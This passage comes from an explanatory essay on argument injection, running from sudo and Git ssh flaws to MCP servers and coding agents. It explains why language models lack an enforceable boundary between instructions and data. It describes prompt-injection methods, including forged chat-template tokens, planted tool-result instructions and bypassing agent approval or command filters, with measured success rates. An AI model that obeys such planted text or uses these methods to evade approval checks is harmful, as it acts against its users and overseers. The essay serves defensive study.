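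The security researcher staaldraad (2019) found that this was not enough, although programmers typically assume that os/exec is safe from command injection. A branch name containing a space stayed in one piece, but Docker did not check that the value was a valid branch name. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-13139* (2019) explains that the value "can be misinterpreted as a flag", or option. An attacker who controlled the address could run commands as the user who started the build. The flaw did not affect people who built from a folder on their own computer. Docker's developers fixed it in version 18.09.4, in March 2019.

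The Go project's own tools had a related flaw, CVE-2025-68119. To download software, they run Git or another version control system and pass it a version string. According to the project's announcement, which Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list, a malicious version string could let an attacker write to files on the user's computer. This could happen only if someone explicitly gave the tools that string, so requests for the latest version were safe. Go's developers added Git's second marker and made the tools reject any version string that begins with a dash or a slash.

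### Windows and batch files

On Windows, even the boundaries between arguments depend on the receiving program. CreateProcess, the Windows function for starting programs, passes on a single string, and the new program splits it. A language that offers an exec-style call on Windows therefore has to join the developer's list into one string that the receiving program will split back into the same list. For `lunch; date`, that means adding quotation marks, which the receiving program removes.

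This usually works because most Windows programs split the string with the same standard C code, though Astrand's 2003 proposal warned that some do not. The most important exception is cmd.exe, the Windows command shell, which has its own rules and also runs batch files (scripts whose names end in .bat or .cmd). In the Python bug report *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True*, a contributor explains that CreateProcess runs a batch file by putting cmd.exe in front of the command line. A developer who runs a batch file therefore gets a shell even after passing a list and asking for no shell.

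The documentation for the programming language Rust stated that a program would receive its arguments unchanged and that no shell would evaluate them. To uphold this guarantee for batch files, Rust's standard library escaped each argument by cmd.exe's rules. In April 2024, *CVE-2024-24576* (Albini, 2024) reported that the escaping was incomplete, so an attacker who controlled an argument to a batch file could run shell commands. The Rust project rated the flaw critical for programs that passed untrusted arguments to batch files. Other uses on Windows, and all uses on other systems, were unaffected.

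The Rust developers improved the escaping but could not find a method that worked in every case. The Python bug report illustrates the difficulty. It describes a way to stop cmd.exe from replacing an environment variable's name with its value, but the method works only in most cases. Since version 1.77.2, Rust has therefore returned an error instead of starting the batch file when it cannot safely escape an argument. This keeps the original promise, since any argument that reaches the batch file is unchanged, but some legitimate calls fail. Developers who trust their inputs or do their own escaping can use a separate function that skips Rust's escaping.

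The fix missed some batch files. Rust applied the special rules only when a file's name ended in .bat or .cmd. Windows ignores spaces and full stops at the end of a file name, so it could run a file as a batch file when Rust had not recognised it as one. *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (Albini, 2024) announced a second fix that September, which covers such names. The project considered this gap low in severity because few programs would meet the conditions for it. As before, the underlying mistake was that Rust and Windows interpreted the same string by different rules.

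Python's developers responded with a warning instead. The contributor to the bug report argued that documenting the risk was all they could reasonably do. Astrand had written in the proposal that the module would "never" start a shell implicitly. In later documentation, Python's developers wrote only that the library "will not implicitly choose to call a system shell", and added that Windows may run a batch file in one anyway. A warning doesn't break existing programs, but it protects only the developers who read it, while Rust's error protects every program built with the new version.

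### Calling a library instead of a program

CISA's first choice, os.mkdir(), avoids the argument list. The function takes the folder's name as a value and has no command-line options to confuse with it, so a user who asks for a folder called `-p` gets one. The coding agent's search tool could work the same way by reading the files itself and matching the text with a library, so that "-v" would only be text to look for. A value may still do harm when it is read correctly. For example, a folder name may lead outside the intended location, and CISA reminds developers in a footnote to the alert to check for this.

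Larger programs have library versions too. Libgit2, gitoxide, go-git, JGit and dulwich can each download a project without starting the git program. Cargo and Poetry, the two exceptions in the July 2026 survey of package managers, use such libraries by default. Jujutsu, a version control system that relies on gitoxide, had no published argument injection flaws at the time of the survey. Go-git had one, in the only part of the library that starts the git program.

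A library can also lack features that people need. Nix, another package manager, reads local projects through libgit2 but runs the git program for downloads, because libgit2 does not support Git's credential helpers, which supply stored passwords. Cargo has a setting that switches back to the git program. When either tool runs git, it passes an argument list again, so its developers again need the marker or a check on values.

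The larger drawback is maintenance. Developers who reimplement Git as a library must reproduce every security fix to how Git writes downloaded files to disk. Libgit2 and JGit have both needed several rounds of such fixes, and Jujutsu's developers had to publish an advisory because gitoxide lacked a check against forged file fingerprints. The survey still considers reimplementation worthwhile because each fix is a specific patch that a developer can apply once, while a program that starts Git needs a correct check at every call, including calls added later.

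## Checks on commands and arguments, from sudoers to coding agents

Most software will continue to run programs such as git, so developers also need ways to check commands before running them. Some checks examine a single value, such as a host name, while others decide whether a whole command may run. An allowlist, the last of the three remedies, can do either. Developers often combine it with two simpler measures, escaping special characters and rejecting values that start with a dash.

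### Escaping and leading-dash checks

Many programming languages have a function that escapes text for the shell, usually by putting quotation marks around it. This prevents command injection, but the shell removes the quotation marks, so a leading dash still reaches the program.

Chauchefoin (2023), in *Wont you please please help me*, a talk from the code-analysis company SonarSource, warned that developers who fix a command injection flaw often leave an argument injection flaw behind. The talk gave the typical developer's objection as "But I used an escape function to make my data safe!" Its examples included Packagist, which serves packages to PHP's package manager, and the editor Visual Studio Code.

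A file named `-v` can be written as `./-v` so that a command doesn't read it as an option, but a host name can't be rewritten this way. A developer who can't rely on the end-of-options marker therefore needs a leading-dash check, which stops with an error if the host name's first character is a dash.

Rejecting values that start with a dash causes almost no problems when legitimate values never start with one, but otherwise it blocks input people need. An application that rejected every search string with a leading dash would protect grep, but nobody could use it to search for "-v".

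A format check is stricter and accepts only values that match a set pattern, such as letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. It still needs a separate rule for the first character. The format check in MITRE's file-listing script failed because it allowed a hyphen anywhere, even at the start.

### The version control flaws of August 2017

On August 10, 2017, the developers of Git, Mercurial and Subversion released coordinated fixes for the same flaw. *end of options* (2026), the July survey of package managers, also lists CVS as affected, but Hamano (2017), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.14.1, v2.13.5, and others*, named only the other three.

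All of them can reach a project through ssh. Hamano (2017), in *connect*, described the argument list that Git built to do this: the ssh program, options such as a port number, the host name from the project's address, and the command to run on the other computer. One of ssh's documented options runs a local command before connecting, so an address whose host name looked like that option could run a program on the user's machine.

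The user didn't have to type that address, because a Subversion project can direct the user's software to fetch some of its parts from elsewhere. According to Apache Subversion's *Arbitrary code execution on clients through malicious svn+ssh URLs*, this exposed even people who had downloaded the project without ssh. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10.

Git's developers banned host names that start with a dash, which Hamano expected to have no effect on real use. A commenter on Phabricator's page about the flaws did find a Tumblr blog whose address begins with a dash, but nobody was likely to fetch code from it over ssh. Mercurial's developers also refused such hosts, according to the change log of Mercurial (2017), and a later entry shows that they escaped the values passed to ssh. Subversion's developers put the marker in their default ssh command and checked the host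 name as well.

Phabricator's *[CVE-2017-1000117, et al] Git, Mercurial and Subversion could all execute arbitrary commands* gives two reasons why the `--` marker alone would not have been enough for Git and Mercurial. First, PuTTY, which many Windows users run instead of the usual ssh, keeps reading options after `--`, as Apache Subversion confirms. Second, all three systems let users substitute their own program or script for ssh. A Phabricator developer, epriestley, thought many of those scripts would mishandle an unexpected `--`, so adding it could break working setups.

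Subversion's developers changed only the default command, which users can override with their own setting, so those scripts kept working. The host name check protects people who use PuTTY, where the marker has no effect.

That check is an allowlist that accepts letters, digits and seven punctuation marks, and rejects a leading dash. Web addresses can represent a character by a numeric code, and the old version of the program decoded the host name only while building the argument list. The repaired version decodes the name first, checks the result and passes on that same string. If the check had come before the decoding, it would have examined a different string from the one ssh received.

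King, in *connect*, added a similar check to another part of Git, which passes a host and port to a proxy program the user has chosen. King put the check close to where Git runs the program, to make it clear that no other path through the code could avoid it. King also explained that the port needs no such check when Git runs ssh, because it follows `-p`. ssh always takes the string after `-p` as its value, so it cannot read the port as an option. In the Phabricator discussion, epriestley suggested that commands would be safer if every value followed a named option in this way, as in `cd --into src/`.

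A developer can still forget the check when adding a new call. The developers of git-annex, which manages large files with Git, tried to prevent such omissions after finding the same ssh flaw in their program. Beaupré's *(stable) fix dashed ssh hostname issue CVE-2017-12976* describes how they searched the code for every place that ran ssh and made each one use a new data type for host names. Only a function that rejects a leading dash can create a value of that type, so a new call that uses the type gets the check even if the developer forgets about it.

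### Allowing a program, or a program with certain arguments

Sudo has long checked whole commands against a file called sudoers, where the administrator sets who may run what. The June 2025 version of the sudoers manual, published by Arch Linux, distinguishes rules that name only a program from rules that also state its arguments.

| Rule in sudoers | What the user may run |
|---|---|
| `/bin/ls` | `ls` with any arguments |
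| `/bin/ls ""` | `ls` with no arguments |
| `/bin/cat /var/log/messages*` | `cat` with any arguments that begin with `/var/log/messages` |
| `/bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$` | `cat` with one file whose name begins that way |

The shortest rule is the most permissive, which may surprise an administrator who reads it as permission to run plain `ls`.

The third rule is meant to let someone read a set of log files, but it also lets them add any other file as a second argument. Sudo receives the arguments as a list but joins them into one string before comparing them with the rule. This removes the boundaries between arguments, and the asterisk in the rule matches spaces. The manual says this is "probably not what was intended".

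The fourth rule excludes spaces by using a regular expression, which can specify a pattern more exactly than a wildcard. Sudo has supported regular expressions since version 1.9.10. When announcing the feature, Sudo (2022) warned that simple wildcards "can easily give more permissions to your users than intended". The announcement's writer also admitted to disliking regular expressions, because people write ones they can't understand the next day.

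Even the sudoers manual contained a faulty wildcard rule, which was meant to let a helper change any user's password except root's. Miller (2015), in *[sudo-commits] sudo changeset 10172:54d793aea6b2*, documented that the rule failed on GNU systems and strengthened the manual's warning about wildcards. GNU programs usually accept options after operands, so a command with an extra option after "root" no longer matched the one the rule forbade. The rule in the current manual allows only one argument, made of letters, digits and underscores, and the manual adds that wildcards cannot express such a rule safely.

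A sudoers rule can also permit every command except certain ones. The manual says this is generally ineffective, because a user can copy a forbidden program and run it under another name, and calls such restrictions "advisory at best". An administrator can tie a rule to a digest, a short code computed from the program's contents, so that a different program under the same name doesn't match. The digest identifies the program but doesn't show what it will do when it runs.

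### Why a list of program names is weak

Editors, mail programs and the pagers that show text one screen at a time often let the user open a shell and run other programs from it. The sudoers manual warns that once sudo has started a program, the program "is free to do whatever it pleases". According to the manual, restricting users to programs that can't open a shell is often unworkable because so many can.

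Options create the same problem even when no one is at the keyboard. As *end of options* points out, Git, Mercurial and ssh all have documented options for running a command that the caller names. The program find can run another program on every file it finds. Other options write output to a file, which may overwrite something important. People need these features. For example, a company may require employees to connect through its own proxy program, which ssh's option makes possible. But a rule that permits "git" with any arguments also permits every command that git's options can start.

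Sudo has two ways to limit what a program does after it starts. One prevents the program from running other programs, but according to the manual, a program with the administrator's rights can still overwrite files. The other intercepts each new command and checks it against the same rules as the original command, but some programs don't work properly under it.

For editing files, the manual recommends sudoedit, which avoids the problem by running the editor with the user's ordinary rights on a temporary copy. Sudo then updates the real file. More generally, it advises administrators to handle anything complicated in a script outside the sudoers file. They can then permit users to run the script, which controls the arguments passed to the underlying program.

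### Argument injection in tool servers

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, and many servers carry out a tool call by running a command-line program. These servers need the same precautions as any other program that passes outside values to a command.

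The protocol's reference server for Git, which other developers can use as a model, had an argument injection flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), two of its tools passed values to git without checking them, so an attacker could overwrite files by supplying an option in place of a revision. GitLab rates the flaw high, at 7.1 out of 10. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GitHub, using a newer version of the scoring system, rated the server's flaws only medium. It also reported that the risk increases when an agent has a tool server for files as well.

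The December 2025 fix rejects any value that starts with a dash, then uses Git to check that the value is a real revision. The revision check isn't enough alone, because a real revision can have a name that looks like an option. The dash check also protects the revision check, which passes the value to Git.

Neither check helps when a value is a proper operand that points to the wrong place. An administrator could limit the same server to one project at startup, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026), the server did not enforce the limit on later tool calls. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* describes another flaw, fixed in January 2026, in which the tool for adding files to a project accepted files from outside it. To prevent this, the server has to work out which file a path leads to and check that the file is inside the permitted folder.

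Developers of other servers repeated the older mistakes:

- In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-p4h8-56qp-hpgv* (2026) reported that mcp-ssh, a server for remote connections, passed host names to ssh without the marker. This was the flaw of August 2017 again.
- In May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44968* (2026) described a flaw in the server for dbt, a tool for preparing data. The server passed arguments as a list and used no shell, but an attacker could still add dbt options through two of the values. One of those arrived as a structured list, so the format of the tool call gave no protection either. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44968*, version 1.17.1 fixes it.
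- In September, OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) reported that git-mcp-server, a separate project from the reference server, lacked a leading-dash check in three tools and could write files outside the project.

According to the mcp-ssh advisory, which CIRCL also lists, a server on the user's own computer needs these checks because the model that calls it "is not trusted". Any web page, email or file that the model reads could influence the arguments it chooses, so an attacker doesn't need access to the computer if the model reads the attacker's text.

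The fix for mcp-ssh combines almost every remedy discussed so far. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34828 · Npm · @Aiondadotcom/Mcp-Ssh*, the developers added the marker and a strict allowlist for host names, and on Windows they replaced the shell with exec-style calls. They also required every host to appear already in the user's ssh settings or list of known hosts. This last check is the most restrictive, since an agent can't connect to a new machine until the user has added it. But it also blocks a well-formed host name that a stranger has planted, which the marker would let through.

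### Permission lists in coding agents

Coding agents often run commands directly because existing programs such as grep are well tested and much faster than anything an agent's developers would write in their place. Asking the user to approve every command would be slow, so many agents have a list of programs that may run without approval. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), a report from the American security company Trail of Bits, gives a simplified example that checks the program's name against a list of six: find, grep, rg, ls, cat and git.

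This is equivalent to a sudoers rule that names a program and allows any arguments. In October 2025, Trail of Bits reported that its researchers had used argument injection to bypass human approval and run code in three popular agents.

Filters that search a command for dangerous text have also done badly. In Adversa AI's *GuardFall* survey, attackers could get past the command filters of every agent tested except one, Continue (summarised in Paganini, 2026, *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*).

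A filter that reads the text of a shell command is checking the wrong thing, because the shell rewrites that text before any program starts. The command `grep error *` contains no option, but the shell adds one to the argument list if the folder holds a file called `-v`. To predict this, the filter would have to reproduce all of the shell's rules and would need the folder's exact contents at the moment the command ran.

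A safer agent turns the command into an argument list, checks that list and passes the same list to an exec-style call, so no shell changes it after the check. Subversion's developers followed the same principle when they decoded the host name before checking it. When sudo intercepted new commands, a program could still change a command's arguments after sudo had approved them but before the command ran. Since version 1.9.12, one of sudo's two interception methods has compared the arguments again before the command runs.

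An agent without a shell loses the shell's ability to connect programs, which developers often use, for example, to search a log, sort the results and count them. The agent then needs several tool calls, or its developers have to build the connections themselves. Those developers also have to expand asterisks into file names, and then check the names.

### Sandboxes, wrappers and lists of safe commands

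Trail of Bits ranks three designs for agents that run commands. It considers a sandbox the most effective, followed by a separate wrapper for each tool and then a bare list of safe commands.

A sandbox limits which files, network connections and other resources a program can reach. Some agents use containers, which give a program its own restricted view of the computer. Others use operating system controls such as Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux. A sandbox doesn't need to detect a dangerous option, because it also restricts any program that the option starts. This is why Trail of Bits puts sandboxing first. It adds that cloud versions of coding agents already use sandboxes, while many versions that run on users' own machines do not.

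It is hard to decide what a sandbox should permit. An agent with no network access can't download a missing library, but one with full access can send private files to a stranger. NVIDIA recommends running fully autonomous agents in isolated virtual machines with limited outgoing connections. Even a strict sandbox has to let the agent change the project it is working on, so a bad command can still damage the project. A sandbox also doesn't correct a misread argument. Grep would still search for "src" instead of "-v" and return the wrong results.

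A wrapper function prevents that error by offering the model one task, such as searching text, and building the argument list itself. Trail of Bits gives a safe example for ripgrep, a search program run as `rg`.

| Part of the argument list | Who chooses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `rg` | the developer | names the program |
| `-C 4 --trim --color=never --heading` | the developer | sets how results appear, with four lines of context |
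| `-F` | the developer | searches for the exact text instead of a pattern |
| `--` | the developer | ends the options |
| the search text | the model | says what to look for |
| `.` | the developer | searches the current folder |

The wrapper starts ripgrep without a shell, so the model controls only one string, and the marker makes that string an operand. The developer doesn't need to know which ripgrep options are dangerous, because the model can't choose any of them.

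The agent can't choose useful options either, so with this wrapper it can't search for a pattern, count matches or look in a different folder. The developer can add each of these as a separate setting, but must then check it, as the Git server's developers learned with file paths. Someone also has to write a wrapper for every program, and a coding agent may need an unfamiliar program for a particular project. A wrapper that omits the marker also has the same flaw as the dbt server.

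A bare list of safe commands takes the least work and lets the agent use every feature of the listed programs. Trail of Bits calls this approach "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox. Blocking all options would make the programs nearly useless, and to block only the dangerous ones, the developer must understand hundreds of options and keep up as new versions add more. Developers who use a list anyway should keep it very short and regularly compare it with public catalogues of programs that attackers can misuse. A shorter list means more requests for approval, which take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save the user.

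The designs also work together. With a wrapper inside a sandbox, the search for "-v" gives the right answer, and the sandbox limits the harm from any mistake in the wrapper.

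## Why a language model has no marker that ends instructions

Ripgrep stops looking for options after `--`, so a wrapper can put `--` before a search string to keep ripgrep from reading the string as an option. Agent developers would like a similar marker for model input, after which the model would treat everything as data and follow none of it as instructions. Chat models already use something close to this.

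### How a chat format marks roles

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so other software has to convert each conversation into one. The developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. Agents also have a role for tool results. A chat template then adds markers that show where each message begins and ends. In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, a message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a second marker, the text and an end marker.

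The markers are usually special tokens, entries in the model's vocabulary that are reserved for structure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "structural delimiters that the model learns to parse". According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, a chat model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without its format.

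### A marker that users cannot type

Each special token also has a written form, a short string of ordinary characters. If a web page contains that string, the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, may convert it into the real marker. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy blames tokenizers that look for special tokens in their input, and compares the result to SQL injection.

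The remedy is to let only trusted software produce the reserved tokens. The template inserts them by number, and the tokenizer encodes the same characters in untrusted text as ordinary tokens. In Willison's example from Microsoft's Phi-3 model, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is token 32001. The `split_special_tokens` setting, which Hugging Face added in August 2023, turns the same characters into six ordinary tokens. A tokenizer in one of PyTorch's libraries does this by default.

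A reserved token is in one respect stronger than the end-of-options marker. Anyone can type two dashes, and they are harmless in a search string only because the program has already read the real marker. A correctly configured tokenizer prevents untrusted text from producing the reserved token at all, so developers can make this marker unforgeable.

Many have not done so. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the setting misses the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results, because the configuration doesn't declare them special. The gap is therefore in the channel through which an agent reads strangers' text. The paper includes an encoder that closes it.

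Other software discards the roles before the tokenizer runs. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) studies a common pattern in which an application turns a template with several roles into a single string and sends it as one user message. The developer's instructions and any injected text then reach the model "on equal footing".

### What the marker does inside the model

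A language model has no equivalent of the line of code that ends getopt's search for options when it reaches `--`. The model converts a reserved token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and puts it through the same calculation as every other token's vector. Any authority the token has comes from training. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to treat the token as the start of a new turn with new instructions because the token appears only at genuine boundaries during chat training. They compared three models before and after this kind of training, and each had a stronger preference for the reserved token afterward.

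They also measured how much the token matters. Their test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a simulated tool result contains a planted instruction to call another tool. They wrapped each instruction in forged role markers and changed only how the tokenizer encoded the markers, so the characters were identical. The table gives the share of 400 cases in which the model made the harmful tool call. The last column gives the results for the same instructions with plain-word role labels instead of template markers.

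| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters as ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Encoding a marker as ordinary text also makes the input longer, which could itself affect a model's response. The researchers checked this by adding the same number of tokens elsewhere while keeping the reserved tokens. Across all their tests, the added length changed the success rate by less than two percentage points.

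For three of the four models, the tokenizer setting removes most of the forged marker's effect, so developers who run these models should turn it on. But the other two columns show its limits. Llama made the harmful call in about half the cases when the planted text contained no template markers, even though genuine markers labelled that text as a tool result. Qwen mostly inferred the forged turn from its wording.

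### Testing the marker against the three conditions

The end-of-options marker works because trusted code puts it before any outside text, the program reads it by a fixed rule, and nothing after it can cancel it. A chat marker can meet the first condition if the tokenizer covers the tool markers and no one flattens the template.

It fails the second, because how strongly a chat marker affects a model differs between models and even between settings of one model. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the success rate for markers encoded as ordinary text fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, although the tool result contained the same text and tokens.

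It also fails the third. A model keeps processing tokens after the marker, and any of them can affect what it does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this effect inside models. They built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity at a token to estimate which role the model assigns to that token. So that each probe would learn only the effect of the markers, they trained it on passages of web text, wrapping every passage in the markers of each of the five roles in turn.

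They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the markers for tool results. Despite these markers, the probes in four open models gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. The models had apparently identified the source by how the text sounded. In a separate test, text registered less as a system message the later it appeared in the sequence, and inserting the system markers made no difference.

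The probes also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to a stranger, the success rate rose from 2% for attempts whose wording registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most.

This result can be reconciled with the other experiment, in which the reserved token made a large difference, because the two studies varied different things. Zhan and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed the token, while Ye and colleagues used wording that conflicted with the token. Both results make sense if the model treats a marker as one piece of evidence about who is speaking, which other evidence can outweigh. An attacker who can't forge the marker can then look for other evidence to supply. When Zhan and colleagues allowed an attacker to search for substitutes for the token, the best one's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage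 points of the rate without the defence.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

Developers who use a company's hosted model usually send it text and can't control the tokens, so many write their own markers into the prompt. They put a document in quotation marks or between XML tags and add a sentence saying that nothing inside is an instruction. Spotlighting, a set of techniques from Microsoft, extends this approach. One version places delimiters around the untrusted text, another inserts an unusual character between its words so that every part looks different, and a third encodes the whole text, for example in base64.

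These techniques help somewhat. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C lists Microsoft's techniques and XML tags among the ways to make injection harder, and warns against any product that claims to stop it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit delimiters, and conjectures that they always will.

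Untrusted text can also include a copy of the prompt's delimiter and appear to end the quotation early. The developer can remove such copies or choose a random delimiter for each request, but a planted instruction such as "Reply in French" doesn't have to escape the quotation, because the model can read it just as easily inside. Encoding the text only delays the problem, because the model must decode a document to summarise it and then reads the planted instruction anyway.

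*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) shows what a marker can achieve when a parser enforces it. It tested defences for software that screens job applications, using 104 synthetic documents and a simulated screening model. The simulation is a short program that removes any text inside a labelled fence and then searches what remains for instructions, so it cannot obey anything inside the fence. Without a defence, every planted instruction changed the outcome. With filters alone, 16.7% still did, and once the applicant's text was also fenced, none did. The last result is therefore no evidence about real language models.

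### What prepared statements do for databases

Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL. A website that lists a writer's articles might paste the name from a search box into a query such as `SELECT title FROM articles WHERE author = 'Jones'`. If the visitor types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quotation after the O, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. This usually produces an error, but an attacker can choose text that makes the command do what the attacker wants. This flaw, called SQL injection, is the one Karpathy had in mind.

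With a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, the program first sends `SELECT title FROM articles WHERE author = ?`. The database parses this and determines which operation to perform, leaving a slot for one value. The program then supplies the name. Because parsing is already finished, the database treats an apostrophe in the name as an ordinary character.

A parameterized SQL query resembles an exec-style call and has similar limits. In a pattern search, a percent sign in the supplied value still matches any text, much as grep still reads a leading dash as the start of an option. A parameter can also hold only a value, not a column name, so a website that lets visitors choose the sort column still needs an allowlist of columns.

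David C argues that developers who expect language models to have an equivalent of prepared statements will misjudge the risk. Prepared statements work because a database treats commands and values differently, whereas in a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The post describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence asking for approval. Sending the CV separately, after the instructions, would not help, because the model has no point at which it stops reading commands, and it interprets the CV by the same calculation as the request to score it.

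The experiments with reserved tokens show that trained models do distinguish instructions from data, so the post slightly overstates the case when it says they make no distinction. Its narrower claim, that models do not *enforce* a boundary between the two, holds up. David C concludes from this that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can normally repair such a program, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If that isn't enough, the task may not suit a language model.

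David C also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many developers had built websites that used SQL without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to their products at a similar stage.

### Whistling into the telephone

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the American security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) compares prompt injection with an older failure in AT&T's telephone network. In the 1960s, the network sent its control signals along the same path as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made that tone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but each change stopped only particular tricks. The lasting solution was Signaling System 7, which became a standard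 in the 1980s and carried control signals on a separate channel, so sounds from a caller no longer affected the switch.

CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, uses the same example and also tells a story about an actor who slipped a wedding vow into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set, which raised the question of whether the vow counted. As with tones on a telephone line, nothing in the spoken words shows whether they belong to the performance.

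The comparison helps explain why an unforgeable token is not enough. Signaling System 7 gave the network a channel that callers couldn't reach, and it also made the switch ignore the voice channel when deciding where to connect a call. An unforgeable token does only the first. The data still influences what the model does, and has to, because the user wants the model to work on its content. Schneier similarly argues that these models are useful because data influences their behaviour, and he expects defences to remain piecemeal until a researcher finds a way to separate data from instructions. He had seen no such breakthrough when he wrote *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) fifteen months later.

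### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues measured this separation in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, presented at a 2025 conference. Their separation score compares how a model responds to the same short instruction in two places. For example, the tester first puts "Reply in French" in the part of the prompt meant for instructions, to confirm that the model can follow it, and then moves it into the data. A model that replies in French the first time and in English the second has separated the two. The score is the share of such successes among the instructions the model followed in the first position.

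*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) reports that none of the models in that study scored highly, and that neither better prompts nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) closed much of the gap. The models are now old, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Later work suggests that the average has improved more than the worst case. In tests by Ye and colleagues, standard injections succeeded no more than 2% of the time against most recent models, but a different style of attack succeeded in more than half the attempts on every model. A separation score is an average over ordinary instructions, so it could rise a lot even if models remained this vulnerable to the second style of attack.

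### The inseparability argument

Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of training can guarantee separation in a standard model. Their argument has three steps.

The first concerns how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from a trusted source. Suppose half the text is trusted and half is not. The lowest possible error rate is then

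error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. It is 0 if the sources look identical, which makes the error 50%, no better than tossing a coin. It is 1 if they never overlap, which makes the error zero. With a distance of 0.98, the error is half of 0.02, or 1%, so a perfect judge would still misplace about ten passages in every thousand. An attacker also chooses the wording. If clever wording reduced the distance to 0.6, the error would rise to 20%.

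The second step in the paper's argument is that untrusted text takes part in the calculations that decide what the model does, such as whether to call a tool. A model that gave such text no weight could not answer questions about it. The third step is that the same content can take endlessly many forms, including paraphrases, translations and odd spellings, while training covers only a finite number. Good behaviour on those forms does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. The paper concludes that nothing inside the shared calculation can guarantee that a model's decisions depend only on what untrusted text means and not on how someone encoded it.

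The formula is a standard result in statistics, and the argument depends on whether the distance is less than 1. For single tokens it clearly is. The word "the" has the same vector in a system prompt and in an email, and the paper reports that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages. But no one expects to identify a source from one word, so the relevant distance is between the representations after the model has taken the context into account, including the role markers. The paper assumes that these two sets of representations overlap, so its conclusion that some error must remain does little more than restate the assumption.

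They support the assumption with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing 300 system prompts with 300 user messages at five depths in the model. The two groups differed most in the early-middle layers and less towards the end. This is weak evidence, because their measure reflects the distance between the groups, and groups can lie close together without overlapping. The two groups also contained different texts, so the comparison mixes the effects of source and subject. The probes of Ye and colleagues are better evidence, because they tested the same messages in different roles. But a probe that misclassifies tool output as user text doesn't prove that the model retains no information about the true label.

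The paper also claims too much in the last step of its proof. Training cannot guarantee correct behaviour on an unseen wording, and the paper mistakenly infers from this that the behaviour will be wrong for some wording. A model that refused every tool call would decide consistently however the text was phrased. A model that obeyed every planted instruction would also decide consistently, so the property in the theorem is at best necessary for security, not sufficient.

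The surviving claim is that nobody can certify a standard model as immune to injection on the strength of its training. That claim doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. In the paper's tests of five known injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every time, and only the length and phrasing of their answers changed.

The paper is also wrong to call role markers forgeable, since a tokenizer can prevent forgery. But the practical conclusion still holds, because the attacker in the tokenizer experiment did nearly as well without the reserved tokens.

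The theorem exempts designs that enforce separation. Some process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or block the paths by which untrusted text could affect decisions. Others leave decisions about tools to software outside the model. The paper also exempts designs that attach a permanent label of origin to every token, and cites one in which instructions and data have different vectors from the first layer onward. This last exemption seems generous. A permanent label makes the source recoverable, so the error in the first step can fall to zero, but the model still has to learn how to act on the source, and the third step applies to that learning as much as to any other.

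### Instructions the user wants followed

Even a perfect marker would leave some cases unsettled. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a program by following its README, the file of directions that comes with most software. The README is untrusted because a stranger wrote it, yet it consists almost entirely of instructions. An agent that treated it purely as data could describe the installation but not carry it out, while an agent that followed every instruction would also carry out any step the stranger had added that had nothing to do with installing the program.

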